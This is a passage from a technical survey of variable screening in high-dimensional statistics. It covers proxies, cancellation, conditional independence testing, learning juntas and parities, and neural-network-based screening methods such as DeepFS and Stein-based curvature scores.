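P outranks X2 whenever ρ is greater than α/(1 + α). With α = 0.5, this threshold is 1/3. At ρ = 0.4, the correlations with Y are 0.89 for X1, 0.54 for P and 0.45 for X2. At ρ = 0.7, P has a correlation of 0.94 and also outranks X1, because it combines information from both signals. Adding independent noise to Y would lower all three correlations by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. If the variables are jointly normal, distance correlation gives the same order.

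A single proxy takes up one place on the list and does little harm. But suppose there are 40 proxies like P with ρ = 0.4, each with its own independent noise. With 200 samples the list has 37 places, which X1 and the proxies would tend to fill, and the screen would lose X2. The sure screening theorem still holds, because X2 has a strong signal of its own and a threshold set below that signal would keep it along with all 40 proxies. The screen loses X2 because the number of places is fixed at 37. With 400 samples the list would have 66 places, and X2 would probably be on it.

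### A relevant feature that is independent of the response

More places would not help with cancellation. Let X1 and X2 be jointly normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and let Y = X1 − 0.6·X2. The function plainly uses X2, but

cov(X2, Y) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

The direct effect of X2 exactly offsets the effect it appears to have through X1. The best prediction of X1 from X2 is 0.6·X2, so Y is the part of X1 that X2 can't predict. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the distribution of Y is the same at every value of X2. Distance correlation, HSIC and every other marginal measure of dependence between X2 and Y therefore have a population value of zero. X2 violates the minimum-signal condition, and increasing the sample size can't fix this. Fan and Lv exclude such cases from their theorem by assuming that the covariance of each active feature with the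 response, divided by its coefficient, is bounded away from zero.

Partial cancellation doesn't require a coincidence, as exact cancellation does, and it can also cause screening to miss a relevant feature in a modest sample. If the coefficient of X2 were −0.5 instead of −0.6, its correlation with Y would be about 0.12. With 200 samples, about 160 of 2,000 unrelated features would exceed that by chance, far more than the 37 places available. Unlike exact cancellation, this problem shrinks with more data, and with 2,000 samples X2 would stand out clearly.

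Whether these two examples count as failures depends on which features the screening is meant to find. *A model-free Screening procedure* (2025) defines the target set as all features correlated with the response and aims to keep all of them while controlling the false positive rate. By that definition, P is a correct selection, and X2 in the cancellation example is not a target. This definition suits a search for disease markers but not a study of which inputs a function uses.

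### Screening again on what is left over

Fan and Lv proposed an iterative version of SIS for both problems. The analyst screens as usual, selects a few of the features that pass with a method such as the lasso, and regresses the response on them. The analyst then screens the features not yet selected against the residuals, the part of the response that the regression leaves unexplained. This process repeats until the number of selected features is just under n.

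In the cancellation example, X1 has a correlation of 0.8 with Y, so the first round finds it. Regressing Y on X1 leaves the residual 0.36·X1 − 0.6·X2, which has a correlation of −0.8 with X2, so the second round easily detects X2, which the first round missed. Proxies for features already in the regression also tend to lose their advantage, because the residuals are uncorrelated with those features.

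Fan and Lv tested this on a larger case of cancellation:

Y = 5·X1 + 5·X2 + 5·X3 − 10.6·X4 + noise

X4 has a correlation of about 0.71 with every other feature, and the others have correlations of 0.5 with one another. In effect, X4 is a component that all the features share, and its negative coefficient removes that component from the response. With 1,000 features and 20, 50 or 70 samples, neither SIS nor the lasso included all four active features among the n − 1 they kept in any run. Iterative SIS included all four in all 200 runs at each sample size. With 100 features and 70 samples, SIS succeeded in 74% of runs, but it kept 69 of the 100 features, so most of those successes were due to chance.

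The remedy adds two assumptions. The first round has to find some useful features, which it can't do if features matter only in combination, and the regression has to describe the effects of those features correctly. Fan and Lv use a linear regression, so the procedure is no longer model-free. Li and colleagues tried an iterative version of distance correlation and found it promising in simulations, but had no theory for it.

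A proxy can also enter in the first round and stay. Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri (2026), in *Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing*, reduce this risk by adding only one feature at a time. At each stage they test every remaining candidate in a linear regression that includes the features already chosen. They add the candidate with the largest test statistic if it exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of candidates. In the proxy example with ρ = 0.4, X1 enters first and X2 second. P's population coefficient is then zero, and the procedure stops.

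For a fixed number of true signals, Kapetanios and colleagues prove exact recovery if the strongest signal still missing beats every proxy by a clear margin, whichever other signals are already in the regression. This condition is much less demanding than partial orthogonality because a weaker signal may rank below a proxy for a while. The condition fails at ρ = 0.7, where P enters first and stays because the basic procedure never removes a feature. They also describe versions that retest the chosen features and can remove an early proxy. Their proof for these versions requires the number of proxies to stay fixed as the sample grows, and they warn that retesting can delete a weak but genuine signal.

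### Using the correlations

Two other methods from 2026 treat correlations among features as information. *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (Sanyal and Prempeh, 2026) first picks a few leading features by their association with the response. It then groups each leader with the features most correlated with it and runs a selection method such as the lasso within each group. A feature with no marginal signal can therefore still be selected if it is strongly correlated with a leader. In the cancellation example, X1 would be a leader, X2 would be in its group because their correlation is 0.6, and a regression on both would reveal X2's effect.

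Their sure screening theorem covers a single round in a linear model. It requires each weak active feature to have a neighbour with a stronger marginal signal, and to be correlated enough with that neighbour to enter its set. The selection method and the rule that merges results from different sets must then both keep the feature. Sanyal and Prempeh report that the gains in simulations depended on the pattern of correlations and the selection method.

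The application to ovarian cancer was inconclusive. Each model's score was the fraction of patient pairs it correctly ordered by survival. Combined with clinical variables, the new method scored highest within the original data (0.640), but SIS followed by a lasso scored highest on a separate data set (0.672). No gene was selected in all five rounds of the internal validation.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity*, replace the marginal score with a small regression for each feature. They first use a lasso to find the feature's neighbourhood, the other features that help to predict it once the rest are given. They then regress the response on the feature and its neighbourhood and use the feature's coefficient as its score. Leaving out features outside the neighbourhood does not bias that coefficient,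 because they carry no further linear information about the feature. In the examples above, this would correctly give P a coefficient of 0 and the cancelled X2 a coefficient of −0.6.

The method still assumes a linear model, but it allows many features to have small effects. Xiong and colleagues also assume that every neighbourhood is small, growing more slowly than √n. For 200 samples, √n is about 14. In the example with 40 proxies, the neighbourhood of X1 would contain X2 and all 40 proxies, so this assumption would be doubtful. The method also fits a separate lasso regression for each feature, so it loses much of the speed that makes screening attractive.

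### Conditioning on a known variable

An analyst can avoid a linear model by measuring dependence with some variable W held fixed. Liu and Wang (2017) do this with conditional distance correlation in *Model-free feature screening for ultrahigh-dimensional data conditional on some variables*. At each value of W, they compute the distance correlation between the feature and the response, giving more weight to samples whose W is close to that value. They then average the squared results over the sample. The population score is zero only if the feature and the response are independent given W.

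In one simulation, W is uniform between 0 and 1, and the effect of the feature X600 is 2·sin(2πW). This effect is positive when W is below one half and negative when it is above, so it averages to zero. With 200 samples and 1,000 features, of which screening kept the top 16, ordinary distance correlation kept X600 in 2% of runs and conditional distance correlation kept it in 99%.

Conditioning did not always work as well. Zhou and colleagues tested the same varying effects with a yes-or-no response and with counts. Another group's version of conditional distance correlation ranked X600 458th on average with the yes-or-no response and 142nd with counts, while Zhou and colleagues' own score ranked it 3rd and 1st. They describe the distance-based method as sensitive to extreme values, but that can't fully explain the results, since a yes-or-no response has no extreme values.

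Liu and Wang assume that the analyst already knows a suitable W, such as a patient's age. In the cancellation example, conditioning on X1 would reveal X2, but only someone who already suspected X1 would think of conditioning on it. Conditioning on all the other features would match the definition of an active feature, but the analyst would soon run out of similar samples to compare as the number of features grew. With Liu and Wang's bandwidth, up to 69% of 200 samples count as close when W is a single uniform variable, but only about five would be close on all of ten independent uniform variables.

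### No universal test of conditional independence

Collecting more samples does not remove this difficulty. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, studied tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. They proved that if a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which it holds, then the test also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence fails. Such a test is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. This is true for every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

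For ordinary independence, shuffling the responses among the samples breaks any link between X and Y, so comparing the real score with scores from shuffled data gives a valid test for any distribution. Testing conditional independence this way would require shuffling only among samples with the same Z, but when Z is continuous, no two samples share a value. Roughly speaking, the distant decimal places of Z could encode the value of X. Z would then determine X, making X independent of Y given Z, but no finite sample could rule out every possible code.

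A screen only ranks features, but its guarantees face the same obstacle. For example, Zhou and colleagues assume that the relevant averages vary smoothly with the conditioning variable, which excludes codes of this kind.

Testing residuals with a general measure of dependence can also give false positives. Shah and Peters give the example X = Z·N1 and Y = Z·N2, where Z, N1 and N2 are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, and both have mean zero at every value of Z, so regressing them on Z leaves them unchanged. But both are more spread out when Z is far from zero, so their squares have a correlation of 0.25. A sensitive test of the residuals would lead us to conclude wrongly that X matters for Y given Z.

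Their own proposal, the generalised covariance measure, uses only the normalised covariance between the two sets of residuals. The test is valid in large samples if the two regressions are accurate enough, meaning that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Because it uses only covariance, the test can miss nonlinear dependence, as Pearson correlation does. For example, it has no power if Y = X² and X is symmetric around zero and independent of Z.

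The theorem does not apply in some situations. If Z takes only a few values, the analyst can run an ordinary independence test at each value and combine the results. A valid and useful test is also possible if the analyst knows the distribution of X given Z, as in an experiment that assigns X at random.

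## Which features does ranking one at a time miss?

A relevant feature can have no marginal dependence on the response even when all the features are independent of one another. This happens when features matter only in combination.

The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR). Let X1 and X2 be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When X1 = 0, Y equals X2, which is 1 half the time. When X1 = 1, Y equals 1 − X2, which is also 1 half the time. Y is therefore independent of X1, and by the same reasoning it is independent of X2. No marginal measure can detect either bit, even though flipping either one always changes Y.

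A marginal screen would rank these two at random among 1,000 independent fair bits. If it has 200 samples and keeps the usual 37 bits, it would keep both about once in 750 attempts. More data would help only because the screen would keep more bits.

The product X1·X2 in the simulations of Li and colleagues was an easier case. If the features are normally distributed, a large positive or negative value of X1 makes the product more variable, and distance correlation can detect this. A bit coded as −1 or 1 always has the same magnitude, so there is no such change in variability to detect.

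### Inputs and hidden units

A small ReLU network can compute XOR with two hidden units:

Y = ReLU(X1 + X2) − 2·ReLU(X1 + X2 − 1)

The second unit is 1 only when both bits are 1, and its correlation with Y is −0.58. The first unit's correlation with Y is 0, but distance correlation would detect the dependence between them, because Y is 1 exactly when that unit equals 1. So screening the units against the output can work here, even though screening the inputs can't.

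The same problem arises on a larger scale in small networks that researchers have trained to add modulo a prime. Suppose a and b are independent and uniform on the whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer c is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. For any fixed a, each of the 113 values of b gives a different c, so c is uniform whatever a is. This makes c independent of a alone and, by the same argument, of b alone.

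Whether a hidden unit depends on c varies with what it computes. Let w be 2π/113. A unit that computes cos(wa) depends only on a, so it is independent of c. But a unit that computes the product cos(wa)·cos(wb) equals

½·cos(w(a + b)) + ½·cos(w(a − b))

The first term is a function of c, because adding or subtracting 113 doesn't change the cosine. The second term averages to zero at every value of c. This unit therefore has a correlation of 0.71 with cos(wc). Screening units by their dependence on the answer could find this unit but would miss the one for cos(wa), even if the network needs cos(wa) to build the product.

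### Screening pairs

An obvious remedy is to score pairs of features. With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 features and about 200 million for 20,000. If the bits are coded as −1 and 1, XOR equals −Xi·Xj, so correlating Xi·Xj with the response would detect it. For other kinds of data, one could compute the distance correlation between the response and the two features together.

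If X1 has a strong effect of its own, all 999 pairs that contain X1 will get high joint scores and can rank above a true interaction. The score should measure what a pair adds beyond the separate effects of its two features, for example by removing those effects from the response first.

Testing pairs of features increases computing time more than it increases the sample size needed. With 1,000 unrelated features, the largest chance correlation is typically about 3.3/√n. With 499,500 unrelated pairs, it is about 4.8/√n. Detecting an interaction of a given strength therefore takes about twice as many samples as detecting a single feature of that strength, but about 500 times as many calculations. Analysts often save time by testing only the pairs in which at least one feature passed a marginal screen, but this would miss XOR.

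A faster method works for independent fair bits. If Y = Xi·Xj, then Y·Xi = Xj, so the analyst can multiply every feature by Y and look for a new column that matches an old one. Valiant, in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, showed how to find one correlated pair of columns without comparing every pair. The algorithm adds columns in groups and compares the sums, then searches only inside the groups that match. With enough samples, the time grows as about p^1.62 instead of p². With a trained network, the analyst can also estimate interactions from its outputs on randomly masked inputs or from the curvature of its output.

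### Functions of a few variables

Scoring pairs also fails when three bits matter only together. The parity of k bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and any k − 1 of those bits are jointly independent of the parity. An analyst who scores groups of features would need groups of five to find a five-bit parity, and 1,000 features contain about 8 trillion such groups.

Computer scientists study this problem as learning juntas. A k-junta is a function of p bits that depends on only k of them. A bit is relevant if flipping it changes the output for at least one input. This is the same as functional reliance when the domain is all possible inputs. In the standard version, the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output has no noise, so there are no proxies and no heavy tails.

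The main obstacle is finding the relevant bits in a reasonable time, not getting enough data. Arpe and Mossel (2008), in *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One*, put the number of examples needed to identify a function of k relevant bits out of p on the order of k·log p + 2^k. For five relevant bits out of 1,000, this is about 80, up to a constant factor.

Marginal screening works well for monotone functions, whose output never falls when a bit changes from 0 to 1. Flipping a relevant bit from 0 to 1 raises the output for at least one of the 2^(k−1) settings of the other relevant bits and never lowers it. The average output is therefore at least 1/2^(k−1) higher when the bit is 1 than when it is 0, which is 1/16 for k = 5. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes how single-variable correlations find all the relevant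 bits of a monotone function.

Parities are at the other extreme, and a better score would not solve the problem. Suppose an analyst can compute the average of any bounded function of the inputs and the response. Different parities of fair bits are uncorrelated, so one such function's squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. An average accurate to 0.01 can therefore detect at most 10,000 of the 8 trillion possible five-bit parities, and in the worst case the analyst would need hundreds of millions of averages.

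Without noise, algebra gets around this limit. Suppose there are three bits, and let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 for the bits in the parity and 0 for the others. Each example gives an equation modulo 2:

- Input 110 with output 1 means s1 + s2 = 1.
- Input 011 with output 1 means s2 + s3 = 1.
- Input 111 with output 0 means s1 + s2 + s3 = 0.

The first and third equations give s3 = 1. The second then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1. With p bits, slightly more than p random examples are usually enough. Solving equations modulo 113 would likewise show which of many numbers go into a modular sum. *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (2019) studies the search for relevant features among inputs of this kind. But one wrong output can spoil the solution, so the method works poorly on noisy data.

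### The best known algorithms

A general junta need not be monotone or a parity. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio found the first algorithm much faster than trying every set of k bits. Their algorithm looks for correlations between the output and products of a few bits. If there are none, the function must be a fairly simple polynomial modulo 2, which the algorithm can find by solving linear equations. Valiant sped up the search for correlations by splitting each product in half and looking for matching halves, as in the search for pairs.

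The running times depend on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two m-by-m matrices takes about m^ω steps. When Valiant wrote, the best bound on ω was just under 2.38, which gives the usual running time of p^(0.6k). *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (February 2026) still gave that figure.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 2.25, which Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists among the results with a formal version in the proof checker Lean. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, followed with an explicit algorithm. Putting 2.25 into the older formulas lowers all the exponents:

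| Algorithm, for independent fair bits | Exponent of p | With ω = 2.38 | With ω = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every set of k bits | k | 1.00k | 1.00k |
| Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, no noise | ωk/(ω + 1) | 0.70k | 0.69k |
| Valiant, no noise | ωk/4 | 0.60k | 0.56k |
| Valiant, some outputs wrong at random | ωk/3 | 0.79k | 0.75k |

OpenAI then proved in November that 2.25 is optimal, as Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts. Better matrix multiplication therefore can't lower these exponents further. The gain may also have little practical value, because such algorithms are usually faster only for enormous matrices.

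For some functions, the exponent does not have to grow in proportion to k. If the output depends only on how many of the relevant bits are 1, the algorithm in *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)* has an exponent of order k/log k. In *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) call it a major open problem whether the exponent must grow in proportion to k for juntas in general when the bits are fair. The new value of ω does not settle this.

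The answer is clearer if the inputs can have any distribution. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) assumes that learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography, takes exponential time. It then proves that for k up to about log p, no algorithm can learn every k-junta under every input distribution much faster than by trying every set of k inputs. The exponent in the running time could fall by a factor of at most about log k · log log p. The result also limits screening, because anyone who knew the relevant bits could predict the output by tabulating it for each of their 2^k settings. Under the same assumption, then, no fast screen of recorded data can always find those bits.

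These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to screen. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, also relies on averages over examples, so it would struggle to learn a parity of many bits from random data. Such functions are therefore probably rare in networks trained this way. But combinations of two or three inputs are easier to learn, and a marginal screen can miss those too.

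### Choosing the inputs

The problem becomes much easier if the researcher can choose inputs and observe the outputs. If two inputs differ in m bits and give different outputs, the researcher can change half of those bits in the first input to their values in the second. When the output is yes or no, the new input must give a different output from one of the original two, and it differs from that original in only about m/2 bits. Repeating this about log2(m) times leaves two inputs that differ in a single bit and give different outputs, which proves that the bit is relevant. For 1,000 bits, this takes about 10 queries.

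Take the parity of bits 2, 3 and 7 out of eight bits. Input 00000000 gives 0 and input 11111111 gives 1.

| Query | Output | Pair to keep | Bits that still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11110000 | 0 | 11110000 and 11111111 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 11111100 | 0 | 11111100 and 11111111 | 7, 8 |
| 11111110 | 1 | 11111100 and 11111110 | 7 |

The researcher has found bit 7 with three queries, while a screen of single bits or pairs could never find it from fair random examples. To find another relevant bit, the researcher draws pairs of random inputs that agree on the bits already found and looks for a pair with different outputs. As long as a relevant bit is still missing, half of these pairs have different outputs if the function is a parity, and at least one in 2^k do for any k-junta. Finding all the bits of a five-bit parity among 1,000 bits would typically take fewer than 100 queries in total.

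No method can avoid the factor 2^k altogether. In *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, Bshouty and Costa (2017) point out that a function can be 0 except when k particular bits take one combination of values. Until a query includes that combination, the function looks the same as one that is always 0. They show that any method needs on the order of k·log p + 2^k queries, and their randomised algorithms come close to this.

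A network's output is often a continuous number, which weakens the result. If the outputs for the first two inputs differ by Δ, the researcher can always keep a pair whose outputs differ by at least half as much as the previous pair's. After 10 steps, the guaranteed difference is only Δ/1,024, so the final bit has some effect but may not be important. The inputs tested along the way may also be combinations that never occur in practice.

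### Changing how often each bit is on

Random examples can reveal a parity if the bits are not fair. Let each bit be −1 or 1 with mean μ, independently of the others, and let the response be the product of k bits. Multiplying the response by one of those bits cancels that bit, because its square is 1. The covariance between the bit and the response is therefore

μ^(k−1) − μ·μ^k = μ^(k−1)·(1 − μ²)

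For fair bits, μ is 0, so the covariance is 0 whenever k is at least 2. With μ = 0.2, each bit is 1 in 60% of samples. The table's last column gives the sample size n at which the bit's correlation reaches 4/√n, a little above the largest correlation expected by chance among 1,000 unrelated features.

| Bits in the parity | Covariance at μ = 0.2 | Samples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.192 | 420 |
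| 3 | 0.0384 | 10,400 |
| 5 | 0.001536 | 6.5 million |

A slight bias helps with pairs but makes little practical difference for larger groups. A stronger bias helps much more, and with μ = 0.9 the five-bit parity needs only about 130 samples. This is because at most one of the five bits is −1 in most samples, so the parity depends on that bit alone.

For other functions, moving away from fair bits can remove a signal instead. Let the output be 1 if exactly one of three bits is 1. With fair bits, the output is 1 with probability 1/4 when the first bit is 1 and 1/2 when it is 0, so a screen would find that bit. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 1/3, both probabilities are 4/9, and each bit on its own is independent of the output.

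Arpe and Mossel proved that such coincidences are limited. If all the bits have the same mean μ, the average output is a polynomial in μ of degree at most k. Its slope is proportional to the sum of the covariances between the bits and the output, so it is zero whenever all the covariances are zero. Unless the function is constant, all the covariances can be zero for at most k − 1 values of μ. Sampling at k different values therefore guarantees that at least one relevant bit has a nonzero covariance at one or more of them. The researcher can then fix that bit and search for the next.

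With this method, k no longer appears in the exponent of p, but the running time still grows quickly with k, especially if the values of μ are close together. Someone studying a network could choose these values freely. For recorded data, Arpe and Mossel suggest using samples from populations in which the features have different distributions.

### When the inputs are also correlated

These results assume independent inputs. If the inputs are correlated, biased sampling may reveal the relevant bits but won't remove proxies. Chandrasekaran and Klivans address both problems for Markov random fields, which are distributions described by a graph of direct links between variables. Each bit is independent of all the others once its neighbours in the graph are known.

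For each bit, Chandrasekaran and Klivans's algorithm groups the samples by the values of the bit's neighbours and computes the covariance between the bit and the output within each group. An irrelevant bit has zero population covariance in every group, because its neighbours account for any link between it and the relevant bits. A relevant bit could also have zero covariance in every group, as in XOR with fair bits. To rule this out, Chandrasekaran and Klivans assume that a small random perturbation has shifted how often each bit tends to be 1. With high probability, every relevant bit then has a clear covariance in at least one group.

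The algorithm runs in polynomial time if k and the number of neighbours per bit are at most of order log p and the links are not too strong. If the graph is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from the inputs alone. The approach resembles the neighbourhood regressions of Xiong and colleagues but does not assume a linear model, so it needs enough samples in each group. The number of groups grows from 1,024 for a bit with 10 neighbours to about a trillion for a bit with 40.

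## How has screening been combined with neural networks?

Deep Feature Screening trains a neural network to compress the data, then ranks the original inputs by their dependence on the compressed version. A more recent method assumes that the unknown relationship between the inputs and the response is a neural network, and derives a screening score from that assumption. Both are designed to find inputs that matter in combination, which ranking each input by its dependence on the response can miss.

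### Selecting inputs during training

The main alternative is to build the selection into the training of a network. LassoNet, which Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a direct link from each input to the output. A lasso penalty pushes the weights of these links towards zero. A constraint also keeps each input's weights into the first hidden layer below a fixed multiple of its direct weight, so an input whose direct weight reaches zero drops out of the network completely. Deep Feature Selection, which Chen, Gao and colleagues published in the same year, puts a selection layer in front of the network and limits how many inputs it can pass on. (A different method from 2016 has the same name.)

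These methods consider all the inputs together, so they can find interactions if training goes well, which it may not with few samples. *Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) compared classifiers that used only the selected features with a classifier that used all of them. LassoNet's selection raised accuracy from 81.0% to 90.5% on a prostate cancer data set but lowered it from 86.8% to 78.4% on another data set, SMK.

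Some network methods now have guarantees that resemble sure screening. *SCAN* (2026) adds up many small networks, each of which takes only a few inputs. Under its conditions, with probability tending to one, every group of inputs that interact in the true function is contained in the inputs of some small network with a nonzero weight. If a group were missing, the fitted function would differ from the true one by at least the size of that group's effect, so no group can stay missing if the fit converges to the true function. For XOR, the guarantee would cover the pair of bits, but it depends on a good fit, which training may not find.

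*Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression* (2024) fits a network to the response and estimates the fitted function's partial derivative with respect to one input. It uses this derivative to test whether the input adds anything beyond the other inputs.

### Deep Feature Screening

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Feature Screening*, train a network first and screen afterwards. Their method, DeepFS, starts with an autoencoder, which squeezes p inputs into a short code of h numbers and then rebuilds the inputs from the code. (A sparse autoencoder does the opposite and makes its code longer than its input.) If there is a response, the code must also predict it. Training minimises

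(error in predicting y from the code) + λ · (error in rebuilding x from the code)

where λ sets the balance between the two. Without a response, only the rebuilding error remains, so the method also works on unlabelled data.

DeepFS then scores each original input by its rank distance correlation with the code, meaning the distance correlation between the input's ranks and the code's ranks. The code has several coordinates, so its values have no natural order. To rank them, the method spreads n points evenly over an h-dimensional cube and pairs each sample with one point, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. Each sample's point serves as its rank. DeepFS keeps the n/log n inputs with the highest scores.

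If the response is the XOR of two bits, X1 and X2, each bit is independent of the response, so screening each one against it would miss both. The unit ReLU(X1 + X2) has a correlation of 0.71 with each bit, so screening against a code that contains this unit would find both. However, the network would first have to learn the unit from the same few samples.

The code can also cause the screen to rank irrelevant inputs highly, because an autoencoder can rebuild many inputs at once by recording what they share. If 200 genes rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the disease, the code will probably track them, and all 200 could score highly. Raising the weight on prediction reduces this problem but makes overfitting more likely.

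Sure screening is also unproven for DeepFS. Earlier work proved it for rank distance correlation with a given response, but DeepFS uses a code learned from the data as the response. In *Deep feature screening* (*Neurocomputing*, 2023), Li, Wang and colleagues left the proof to a follow-up paper, but no such proof seems to have appeared since.

### How well DeepFS works

Li, Wang and colleagues ran four kinds of simulation, each 500 times. They compared DeepFS with iterative SIS, a version of the lasso and four network methods, including LassoNet. The table shows the average share of active features each method found. For simulations with a correlation setting, the results are for a setting of zero.

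| Simulation | n | p | DeepFS | Best other method | LassoNet | Iterative SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no response, 10 active | 200 | 1,000 | 66% | 64% | 57% | 46% |
| Same | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84% | 81% | 81% | 57% |
| Cauchy features with products, 6 active | 200 | 1,000 | 59% | 45% | 42% | 45% |
| Same | 1,000 | 3,000 | 64% | 56% | 56% | 43% |
| Nine breast cancer measurements plus noise | 116 | 1,000 | 62% | 54% | 31% | 20% |
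| Same | 116 | 10,000 | 51% | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| Two groups without labels, 10 active | 200 | 1,000 | 70% | 66% | 59% | not applicable |

DeepFS came first in every setting except a simulation with strongly correlated features, where another network method, FsNet, found 68% of the active features and DeepFS found 66%. But DeepFS still missed many active features, which is a serious weakness in a first step. Even with 1,000 samples and room to keep 144 of the 1,000 features, it missed 16% of the active ones in the yes-or-no simulation.

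The comparison also leaves out the most informative competitor, a screen that uses rank distance correlation with the response itself. Ranks would help with Cauchy features whether or not a network is used, so without that competitor the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the network and how much from the score.

Another reason the breast cancer simulation favours DeepFS is that an autoencoder could pick out some of the real measurements whether or not they predict cancer. Li, Wang and colleagues took nine real measurements from 116 people and added independent random noise as the irrelevant features. Some of the real measurements, such as glucose, insulin and an index computed from the two, are closely related, so they help the autoencoder to rebuild one another.

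The real data came from four gene-expression studies with 62 to 111 samples and 2,000 to 11,340 genes. Li, Wang and colleagues selected between 10 and 150 genes and trained a small network on them to classify held-out samples. DeepFS had the highest accuracy on all four data sets, and codes of 5, 10 and 15 numbers gave similar results. Each test set held only 10% of the samples, which was about six people in the colon cancer study. Averaging over 10 random splits reduces the resulting noise, and a second analysis with larger test sets showed a similar pattern. But high accuracy doesn't show that the selected genes are the active ones, since genes correlated with the active ones can also predict well.

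### A score from average curvature

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, select features without training a network. They assume that y = g(x) + noise, where g is an unknown ReLU network, and later extend the method to smooth functions that such a network can approximate. The network can be written as g(x) = f(W1x), where W1 is the matrix of first-layer weights, with one column for each input, and f is the rest of the network. An input is irrelevant if its column is all zeros.

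The method uses a formula that Charles Stein published in 1981. Suppose first that there is one input with a standard normal distribution, whose density is φ(x). Differentiating the density twice gives φ″(x) = (x² − 1)φ(x). Integrating by parts twice then moves both derivatives from g to φ:

E[g″(x)] = ∫ g″(x)φ(x) dx = ∫ g(x)φ″(x) dx = E[g(x)(x² − 1)]

The left side is the average curvature of g. The right side contains no derivatives, so an analyst can estimate it without knowing g by averaging y(x² − 1) over the samples, which also averages out the noise. Similarly, with independent standard normal inputs, taking one derivative in each of two inputs gives E[∂²g/∂x_j∂x_k] = E[y·x_j·x_k].

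For normal inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, these formulas combine into

T(x) = Σ⁻¹xxᵀΣ⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹

E[y·T(x)] = E[Hessian of g]

The Hessian is the p-by-p table of second derivatives. Since g(x) = f(W1x), each derivative of g brings in one factor of W1 by the chain rule, so

A = E[y·T(x)] = W1ᵀ · E[Hessian of f] · W1

A ReLU has no ordinary second derivative at its kink, but the formula still works if we treat the second derivative there as a spike. For y = ReLU(x), E[y(x² − 1)] is 0.40, the density of x at the kink.

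If input k is irrelevant, its column in W1 is zero, so row k and column k of A are zero. To find all the relevant inputs, Du and colleagues assume that the middle matrix, E[Hessian of f], is invertible. The eigenvectors of A with nonzero eigenvalues then span the same space as the rows of W1, so input k is relevant exactly when at least one of these eigenvectors has a nonzero entry in position k. The selector estimates A, takes its leading eigenvectors and keeps the inputs with large enough entries. Du and colleagues prove that this recovers the exact set of relevant inputs with high probability if n is at least of order p², which is on the order of a million samples for 1,000 inputs.

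### Screening on the diagonal

To reduce this requirement, Du and colleagues add a screen that scores input k by |A_kk|, the size of its entry on the diagonal of A. The analyst keeps the top fraction, recalculates A for the remaining inputs and repeats until about n^(1/3) are left, then uses the eigenvectors to make the final selection. With s relevant inputs, the theorem requires n of order s·log p instead of p². But n must also be of order s³ for all s relevant inputs to be among the n^(1/3) that the screen keeps. For 20 relevant inputs out of 10,000, s·log p is about 184 and s³ is 8,000, up to constant factors.

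Unlike the usual marginal measures, the score accounts for proxies. Entry k of Σ⁻¹x is the part of x_k that the other inputs can't predict, divided by the variance of that part. An irrelevant input therefore has a population score of zero, however strongly it is correlated with relevant ones. The score requires Σ⁻¹, but the sample covariance matrix has no inverse when p exceeds n, so Du and colleagues use an adjusted estimate in their experiments. Their theorem for an estimated covariance again requires n of order p².

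### Where the screening step fails

With independent standard normal inputs, A_kk equals cov(y, x_k²). The screen therefore looks at one input at a time and detects only one kind of dependence. Take y = x1·x2. The covariance of y with x1² is E[x1³]·E[x2] = 0, and the same is true for x2². But the off-diagonal entry is E[x1²·x2²] = 1, so the part of A for these two inputs is

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
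| x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix's eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each has nonzero entries for both inputs. Both x1 and x2 can be identified from the full matrix, but the screen may discard them before the selector runs. Distance correlation, however, can detect each input of such a product.

x1 and x2 are somewhat more likely than irrelevant inputs to rank highly by chance, because their estimated scores vary about 2.2 times as much. With a large sample, each would reach the top 10% about 46% of the time, and more data would not raise this figure.

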